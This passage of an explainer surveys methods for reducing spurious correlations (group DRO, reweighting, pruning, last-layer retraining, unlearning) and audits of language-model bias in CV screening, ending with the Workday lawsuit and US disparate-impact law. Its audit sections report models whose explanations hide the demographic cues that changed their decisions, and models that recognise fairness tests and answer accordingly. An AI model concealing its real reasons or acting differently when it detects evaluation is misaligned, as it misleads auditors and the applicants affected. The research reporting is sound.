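Another reply is that the recorded labels are themselves unjust, so accuracy against them is the wrong test. Suppose a group has 100 sick patients and doctors recorded 25 of them as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes scores 100% on these patients, while a model that finds all 100 scores 75%. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* accepts that test records from the same source as the training records contain the same bias. Jones and Glocker therefore define the fairest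 model as the one that would perform best on data without unfair influences, even if such data exists only in theory.

This is a good reason to distrust the accuracy figures, but it doesn't show that erasure is the right remedy. In the medical experiments, the researchers tested against labels they knew were correct, and erasure still gave little benefit when the training labels were biased. Erasing race also wouldn't have fixed the hospital tool that predicted cost instead of need. Complete erasure would give Black and white patients the same distribution of scores, but if Black patients are sicker on average, they would still get fewer places in the programme than their health warrants.

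## What can be changed in the data or the training instead?

Erasure is meant to hide the protected attribute from a model. Other methods leave the attribute in place and change the training data, or how much each example counts, so that relying on the attribute helps the model less. Researchers often test these methods on the CelebA task of telling blond hair from dark, where sex is the spurious attribute. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of training pictures in each group.

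| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are, so a network that classifies every man as dark-haired is rarely wrong about men. Blond men are the exceptions, like the reliable borrowers in group 0.

### Balancing the groups

*Subsampling* keeps 1,387 random pictures from each group and discards the rest. Half of the remaining women and half of the remaining men are blond, so sex no longer helps to predict hair colour. But this leaves only 5,548 of the 162,770 pictures.

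*Reweighting* keeps every picture but draws equally often from all four groups during training. Each picture of a blond man counts about 29 times as much as before, and each picture of a dark-haired woman counts a little over half as much. Amsterdam reweighted its fraud cases for the same reason.

A large network can cancel the effect of reweighting by memorising the blond men. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because it trains faster and its results are more stable over long training.

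A developer who doesn't know anyone's sex can still balance the data by hair colour. This helps blond men because blond people of either sex are rare in the data. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, reweighting by hair colour alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.9%, against 84.3% for reweighting all four groups.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Fixed weights depend on a group's size, but some groups are also harder to learn than others. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which adjusts the weights during training. Instead of minimising the average loss, or error, group DRO looks for the model weights θ that achieve

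min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss on group g) ].

It does this by giving each group a weight, which starts out equal for all groups:

1. Take a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply its group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, then rescale all the group weights to sum to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on this example, in proportion to its group's weight.

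Suppose η is 0.5 and the loss is 2 for blond men and 0.1 for each of the other three groups. Updating each group's weight once at these losses raises the weight on blond men from 25% to 46%. If their loss later falls below the others', their weight shrinks again.

In the loan example, group DRO would select the rule based on bank statements, because its worst-group accuracy is 80%, compared with zero for the rule based on group membership.

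Group DRO can also fail when a network memorises its training data. When Sagawa and colleagues let networks fit the CelebA training pictures perfectly, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new pictures. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a perfect fit, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Stopping after one pass through the data gave 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ordinary training. The penalty isn't enough without group weights, because a network that can't fit everything fits the rarest group worst.

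Adjusting the weights during training matters most when a group's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. In one task, the model had to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and words like "never" were the shortcut. Fixed weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO, which adjusts the weights, reached 77.7%.

### Retraining only the last layer

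In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) start with a network that has already learned the shortcut. They discard its last layer, freeze the rest, and train a new last layer on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%.

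It works because the network had learned the legitimate feature but gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird type. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had been pretrained on everyday photographs, which may have taught it to recognise birds, but the researchers found similar results on other data without pretraining.

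Retraining the last layer can't recover every feature. When a simple digit always matched the label, the network's representation could no longer be used to tell accurately whether the other half of the picture showed a car or a truck. Retraining also leaves sex encoded in the representation, so it can't replace erasure when an organisation wants to share representations without revealing people's sex.

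### How much do these methods gain over ordinary training?

The table compares worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The first column of figures comes from the papers by Sagawa and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues, and the second from Idrissi and colleagues' own tests. The "Just Train Twice" method does not use sex labels in training.

| Method | Earlier or original figures | Idrissi and colleagues | Where it uses sex labels |
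|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8% | 79.7% | Choosing settings |
| Reweighting groups | 83.3% | 84.3% | Training and choosing settings |
| Subsampling groups | – | 85.6% | Training and choosing settings |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 86.9% | Training and choosing settings |
| Last-layer retraining | 88.3% | – | Last layer and choosing settings |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 75.6% | Choosing settings |

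Group DRO beats ordinary training by 41 points in the first set of figures but only 7 in the second, mostly because ordinary training scores higher in the second. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method, including the learning rate and the number of pictures per training step, and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation pictures. The remedies therefore look better against the usual figure of about 47% than they would against carefully tuned ordinary training.

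That tuning also requires knowing people's sex in the validation pictures. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. The drop was smallest for subsampling groups, while accuracy for Just Train Twice fell from 74.1% to 54.4%, below the 57.9% for ordinary training. Having a few hundred labelled exceptions for validation may therefore improve worst-group accuracy more than using a more sophisticated training method.

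### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Just Train Twice first trains a model briefly, on the assumption that it will learn little besides the shortcut. It then trains a second model on data in which every example the first model got wrong appears several times.

In the loan example, a first model that follows group membership misclassifies 50 reliable borrowers from group 0 and 50 defaulters from group 1. Including each of them nine times in the training data gives every combination of group and outcome 450 examples, so the lender balances the groups without knowing who belongs to which. But any borrowers the model gets wrong because their labels are wrong would also count nine times. The method also cannot find mistakes that match the labels, such as the hospital tool's low scores for very sick patients.

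BLIND, the method for text by Orgad and Belinkov, looks for examples that seem too easy to judge. A second network, the success detector, sees the main model's representation of a text and predicts whether the main model will classify it correctly, without knowing the right answer. If the detector can tell, Orgad and Belinkov take this as a sign that the main model is relying on a simple feature. The text's loss is then multiplied by

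(1 − p)^γ,

where p is the probability the detector gave to what actually happened, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, a text with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.5 gets 0.25.

Simple features are sometimes legitimate, so BLIND can also reduce the influence of good evidence. Orgad and Belinkov compared it with a version whose detector uses labels to predict race or gender. The table shows results for the language model BERT, including the typical gap in true positive rates between groups.

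| | Tweet sentiment, accuracy / racial gap | Occupation, accuracy / gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% / 0.267 | 86.4% / 0.136 |
| BLIND | 76.1% / 0.240 | 82.6% / 0.137 |
| Version with race or gender labels | 76.2% / 0.124 | 83.4% / 0.122 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.7% / 0.194 | 84.6% / 0.136 |

BLIND achieved less than a fifth of the labelled version's reduction for sentiment and none for occupation, although it improved some other fairness measures for occupation. Its advantage is that it needs no group labels, even for choosing settings. Orgad and Belinkov chose the strongest settings that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy.

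### Removing a few hard examples

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, studied which training examples cause a network to learn a spurious correlation. They drew a line through 100 pictures of one class, 0.2% of the training set, then tested the network on pictures of another class with the same line.

The network classified almost none of the test pictures by the line when the 100 pictures were the easiest of their class to recognise, but it misclassified nearly all of the test pictures when the 100 were the hardest. With the easy pictures, the network used the line early in training and later stopped, probably because it soon learned to recognise these pictures without the line, so training on them no longer reinforced the shortcut.

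The same pattern appeared in CelebA with a different task. The network had to recognise a person's sex, and in the training data 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the tenth of the men with glasses who were hardest to recognise greatly improved accuracy for women with glasses, but removing the easiest 97% did not help.

This suggests a remedy in which developers measure each picture's error early in training, remove the hardest few pictures from every class, and restart training. In NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim says the technique works even when developers don't know which spurious correlations a model relies on.

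The paper supports removing the hardest examples only for weak shortcuts, which appear in a minority of a class's pictures. When a shortcut is strong, the pictures that have it become easy, and the hardest pictures are those without it. In the loan example, removing the hardest files would delete the reliable borrowers of group 0. For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels and remove hard examples only from the groups that fit the shortcut. A developer who knows nothing about the shortcut has no obvious way to tell which version is safe.

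With group labels, pruning reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on the Waterbirds pictures, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training. On the sentence-comparison task it reached 75.9%, below group DRO's 77.7%, despite the paper's claim to match the best methods. But *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing pruning algorithms designed to shrink datasets can produce highly biased classifiers.

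The examples that cause a shortcut also have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took networks that had already learned a rare shortcut and trained them for 70 more passes without the examples that had caused it, but the shortcut remained.

### Several shortcuts, or the wrong one

Correcting one shortcut can make a model worse for some people when another shortcut remains. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a simple linear model. Each feature adds to the score for the right answer when it points to that answer and subtracts from it when it points to the wrong one, and the prediction is correct if the total is positive.

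Suppose hair colour has a strength of 5 and sex has a strength of 6. Suppose also that blond people are more often outdoors in the training pictures, which gives the setting a strength of 2. The table shows the totals for blond people.

| | No correction | Setting corrected | Sex corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman outdoors | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Woman indoors | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Man outdoors | 1 | −1 | 7 |
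| Man indoors | −3 | −1 | 3 |

Without a correction, the model classifies a blond man outdoors as blond only because the setting offsets the effect of his sex. Correcting only for the setting therefore makes the model misclassify him. Correcting only for sex makes every prediction right, because hair colour outweighs the remaining shortcut, the setting.

Alavi proves that in this model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can harm particular groups. The proof assumes that the shortcuts are independent of each other among people with the same label, which is often untrue of personal attributes. Tests on deep networks showed the same pattern.

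Alavi's method edits the training examples instead of using group labels, for instance by replacing a picture's background while keeping its label. An automatic check must confirm that the edit hasn't changed what the model is meant to predict. If an edit turned a blond man's hair brown and the label stayed "blond", the model would learn that hair colour is unreliable. In one simulation with otherwise perfect data, a single such error among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. A penalty on large weights made the model more tolerant of such errors.

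A developer may also correct for a shortcut by using labels for a related attribute. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO with labels for lipstick instead of sex, along with four distractor attributes such as smiling and glasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick was good enough because it is closely related to sex, and an attribute unrelated to the shortcut would not help.

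Adding more attributes to be safe makes the groups smaller and more numerous. Those five attributes and hair colour divide the pictures into 64 groups, some of them very small. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) warns that worst-group accuracy becomes unreliable with many small groups, since one difficult group can determine the result. It suggests measuring accuracy on the three worst groups instead.

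### Recent comparisons and unlearning

Methods that use group labels have improved only modestly on CelebA. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91% to 92% for newer methods, compared with 88.3% for group DRO. Methods without group labels have had more room to improve. *SAGE* (2026) adds generated pictures to the training data. It uses no group labels, even to choose settings, and beat the best earlier method with that restriction by 7.7 points.

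Large vision-language models raise a different problem, because developers usually start from a finished model, and choosing a larger one does not reliably remove its shortcuts. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to make such models forget the link between an object and its usual background. Its best-performing version, which is part of a framework called PURGE, works as follows:

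1. A language model suggests backgrounds that often accompany an object, and a detector finds them in the pictures.
2. Pictures of the object without those backgrounds form the *retain* set. Pictures of the backgrounds without the object form the *forget* set.
3. Further training rewards the model for recognising the object in the retain set and penalises it for reporting the object in the forget set.

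PURGE raised worst-group accuracy on the paper's own test from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. On Waterbirds, using the smaller model CLIP, it reached 79.6%, compared with 73.7% for group DRO and 54.4% for ordinary training. That ranking may apply only to CLIP, since Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with group DRO on a different network. The exact gains are also uncertain, because the paper gives two accuracies, 71.9% and 78.3%, for what appears to be the same version of LLaVA on the same benchmark.

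These tests concern objects and backgrounds, which software can separate fairly well. Race in an X-ray is much harder to isolate, and according to the paper, the method will probably work less well when the two kinds of evidence are entangled.

### Does better worst-group accuracy bring equalized odds?

The four CelebA groups combine the label with sex, so their accuracies directly determine the error rates that equalized odds compares. Accuracy for blond men is the men's true positive rate, and accuracy for dark-haired men is one minus their false positive rate. If the worst group's accuracy is w, every group's accuracy lies between w and 1, and therefore

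gap in true or false positive rates between the sexes ≤ 1 − w.

At group DRO's 88.9%, neither gap can exceed 11.1 points. At 47.8%, a gap could be as large as 52.2 points.

Below that limit, the two goals can diverge. Suppose one model recognises 80% of blond men and 82% of blond women, while another recognises 88% and 97%. The second is better for both sexes, and therefore for the worst group, but its gap is 9 points instead of 2. Choosing by the gap alone would favour the first model, levelling down accuracy for both sexes.

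The evidence from real tasks is mixed. In Orgad and Belinkov's tests, Just Train Twice narrowed the gap in true positive rates on the sentiment task but not on the occupation task. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested the reverse, adjusting models' cutoffs to enforce equalized odds. Accuracy in the worst demographic group fell by 13.3 points. When the measure weighted each label equally, the loss was 3.2 points, so much of the apparent conflict between equalized odds and worst-group accuracy came from how the paper measured accuracy.

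Fully meeting both goals would not remove the conflict with calibration. A model that was 90% accurate in all four CelebA groups would satisfy equalized odds exactly. But because few of the men are blond, its "blond" predictions would be correct 74% of the time for women and only 16% of the time for men.

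## How do language models treat names, colleges and dialect in hiring?

Reweighting and pruning work on training examples that a developer can sort into groups. Employers who screen CVs with a language model usually don't have such examples, because another company trained the model. Almost any phrase in a CV can also hint at the writer's sex or race. Amazon had part of this problem years earlier with a simpler tool.

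### Amazon's 50,000 terms

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five anonymous insiders. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men.

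By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool's ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". It gave little weight to common programming skills, presumably because nearly every applicant lists them, so they don't help distinguish between applicants. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

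Amazon edited the software to ignore the offending terms, but the insiders said the models could still find other ways to discriminate. For example, suppose five words remain that don't individually look like proxies for gender. Each is twice as common on women's CVs as on men's, and they occur independently within each group. A woman's CV is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as a man's to contain all five.

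Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, both because the tool was biased and because it recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

A language model responds to combinations of words across the whole CV, so an employer cannot edit a list of terms as Amazon's developers could. The employer can remove the name, but the colleges, clubs and turns of phrase remain, and some of them are evidence of merit. The model learns its associations from web text and its developer's later training. The employer mainly controls the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each CV.

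Researchers test language models the way economists have long tested employers, by sending them CVs that differ only in a cue such as the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites an early test of employers in Boston and Chicago, in which CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

### Dialect and job assignment

Dialect is another possible cue besides a name. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether dialect alone affects which jobs a model associates with a person. The study used an existing dataset of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake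 up from a bad dream". The study also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because people who write differently often write about different things.

The researchers put each tweet into a prompt about the person who wrote it and compared the probabilities the model assigned to different occupations. The prompts never mentioned race. The tests covered 12 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

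Across 84 occupations, the models on average associated speakers of African American English with jobs less strongly than speakers of Standardized American English. The jobs they linked most closely to African American English included cook, soldier, guard and several kinds of entertainer. Those they linked least closely, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Among the occupations with a prestige rating, the strength of this link accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

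Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors to see whether the models mark down any non-standard writing. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results.

The standard remedies did not reduce prejudice against speakers of the dialect. Larger models showed less prejudice when a prompt named African Americans but more when it only used the dialect. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made the adjectives that the model openly applied to African Americans much more favourable but had no significant effect on those it associated with the dialect.

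The experiment tests a model's associations rather than its hiring decisions. Few people write a CV the way they write a tweet, and employers don't ask models to guess an occupation from one sentence. The result is more relevant to tools that read applicants' social media posts, cover letters or interview transcripts.

### Fair in a simple test, biased in a realistic one

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each person. They changed the names and pronouns so that the same CV appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles.

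The prompt in the simple test contained little besides the CV and the instruction, while the realistic test added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The table shows the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means that Black candidates or women had the higher rate.

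| Model | Race gap, simple test | Race gap, with details about Meta | Gender gap, with details about Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

The instructions against discrimination seemed to work in the simple test but not with realistic prompts, although GPT-4o favoured women by about 4 points even in the simple test. The gaps also varied with the wording of the instruction. Mistral's race gap was 4 points with one instruction and 15 with another.

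Gaps of similar size remained when the researchers deleted the passages in Meta's description that praise diversity and might have led the models to favour Black and female candidates. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering reduced the racial gaps, though GPT-4o's gap still averaged about 4 points. When the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gaps ranged from about 5 to 8 points. An employer could therefore test one version of a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a sentence about how selective the job is.

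### College names and silent reasoning

Bias persisted after names were removed. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added one line listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mainly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). In all four open models tested, candidates linked to the historically Black colleges had higher interview rates, by 2.3 to 7.6 percentage points on average.

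A college's name also indicates its prestige and subject strengths, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the models responded to race. The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers suppressed a signal for race that they had found using other data, which is better evidence.

The researchers searched the models' written explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also found none when they looked at 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its decision when only the demographic cues changed. In one pair of otherwise identical CVs, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was mostly in government.

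Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their system uses a language model to propose attributes that might affect decisions, then adds or removes each one and checks whether decisions change without the explanations mentioning it. On seven models, it found hidden gaps of about 3 to 5 points, all in favour of women or Black candidates. One model also favoured Spanish speakers.

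These results are not independent confirmation, because the CVs came from Karvonen and Marks's dataset. The models also sometimes mentioned race or gender in their explanations. The system set aside many race and gender effects because such mentions were too frequent, although it counted even statements that the attribute was irrelevant.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's remedy changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. It is a relative of linear erasure and works as follows for race:

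1. Run the model on artificial scenarios about Black and White people, and average its activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u. The midpoint between them is b.
4. Whenever the model reads a CV, move every activation v along u until it reaches b.

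As a formula, the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along u. If the White average were at 3 and the Black average at 1, every activation would move to 2, whatever its original position. A second direction does the same for gender.

The midpoint matters because a position of zero may be far from the model's normal activations. In early tests, moving activations to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

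The method has no proof like the one for LEACE. Because step 2 rescales the difference between the averages, u may not point exactly from one average to the other, so some of the difference can remain. The evidence for the method comes from experiments, in which the edit reduced the racial gaps with Meta's details to 0.6 points or less and the college gaps to about 2 points or less, although the artificial scenarios contained no real CVs.

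The paper's claim that all gaps fell below 2.5 points refers to averages over the four instructions, but an employer would use only one. With a single instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points in one test and the mainly White colleges by 4.5 points in another. These figures are imprecise because there were only 111 CVs.

### What did the edit cost?

The next table shows interview rates before and after the edit, calculated from the paper's data for the test with Meta's details. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.

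| Model | White candidates, before / after | Black candidates, before / after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% / 79.5% | 80.7% / 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% / 66.9% | 58.6% / 67.1% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% / 86.5% | 85.1% / 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% / 33.2% | 45.5% / 32.7% | −0.1 |

The edit caused little loss of general ability except in Gemma-3 12B, but it changed how selective some models were. Mistral reached equality almost entirely by accepting fewer Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B accepted far more people of both races, so the edit did more than remove a racial preference. When the prompt included General Motors' details and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the edit raised this model's acceptance rate from 59% to 74%.

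Nobody knows whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates, because the CVs had no labels showing who would do the job well. To edit a model this way, an employer would also need access to its activations, which sellers of closed models do not normally provide.

### Does the bias always run the same way?

Other audits have found the opposite bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a large experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men with comparable qualifications. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists several more studies that found penalties for minority applicants, and one in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised the same groups when setting salaries.

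The age of the model may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, matched to real job adverts, that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 models released from 2024 to April 2026, none significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

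Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in web text and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only early model in the comparison, and a model's size or developer may matter as much as its release date. A small Llama model from July 2024 had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while a larger one released four months later had almost none.

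These small gaps are consistent with Karvonen and Marks's simple test, in which most models looked fair. A test with 111 CVs cannot reliably detect a one-point difference, but a test with 24,024 pairs can. The size and direction of the larger gaps cannot be inferred from the simple test.

### Tests of models from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated an application, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the true gap is probably no more than half a point.

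The study also shows how an audit can mislead. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them all equal. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of fairness about race in particular. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described a fairness or bias test. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, only 2% of the models' open-ended answers described it that way. The models also favoured candidates listed first, and this advantage was at least as large as any demographic effect on the rankings.

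This is good evidence that names alone have little effect in a short prompt. But the prompts were minimal, like those in Karvonen and Marks's simple test, so the study does not show whether adding company details to the prompt would bring the gaps back in these newer models.

Roy and colleagues tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, on Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes protected by India's constitution, and on other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference between the two groups in scores or shortlisting, but individual scores sometimes diverged sharply. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from an IT worker's CV, one model scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78, although both had scored 85 with the full CV. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some favoured one group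 and some the other, so they are not evidence of caste bias, though the difference is still arbitrary for the applicant with the lower score.

Developers have also had more reason to correct for names than for any other cue. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts. The table compares how much a Black name and African American English each change the share of "yes" answers.

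| Question | Black name instead of White name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable on average, and all 19 rated speakers of the dialect as less hireable. An audit that changed only names could therefore find a small advantage for Black applicants and miss the much larger penalty for dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can see most easily.

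The dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg wrote for the test. The dialect was compared only with standard English, so the result could reflect a penalty for informal writing in general rather than for this dialect. Hofmann and colleagues ran checks that make a general penalty less likely, but they ran them on older models.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal challenge to automated hiring concerns Workday, whose software large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

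In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Gao and colleagues describe them as class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. The case also includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

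Workday denies the allegations and has argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply to the case. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose a company based in California to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world.

At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the June ruling does not establish that the software discriminates. It also leaves open which features the software uses, whether any of them stands in for race, age or disability, and whether the software caused Mobley's rejections. More than 100 rejections could have many explanations. The CV audits do not answer these questions, because they tested general-purpose language models with researchers' prompts, not Workday's product. Evidence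 would have to come from Workday's records, such as rejection rates for applicants with similar qualifications.

### Disparate impact in employment law

An applicant can claim disparate impact without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. In 2026 the CFPB removed the disparate impact test from its credit rules because it found no language about effects in the credit statute. No agency can do the same for employment, because Congress wrote the test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while separate laws cover age and disability.

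The federal government has nevertheless withdrawn support for such claims. President Trump's executive order of April 2025 covers employment as well as credit. It gave the Attorney General and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, 45 days to review pending disparate-impact cases. The order cannot repeal the statute, so workers can still sue, but they may have to sue without the agency's help. Applicants may also never learn that an employer used an automated tool, as Goodman told Reuters.

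Title VII normally requires a worker to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, which is difficult when a model processes a whole CV and has no list of features. However, if the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute says a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The remaining steps are much the same as in lending. The employer must show business necessity, and even then the worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

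An edited model like Karvonen and Marks's might qualify as such an alternative, but the worker would need evidence that it selects suitable employees about as well as the unedited model. Karvonen and Marks did not measure this.
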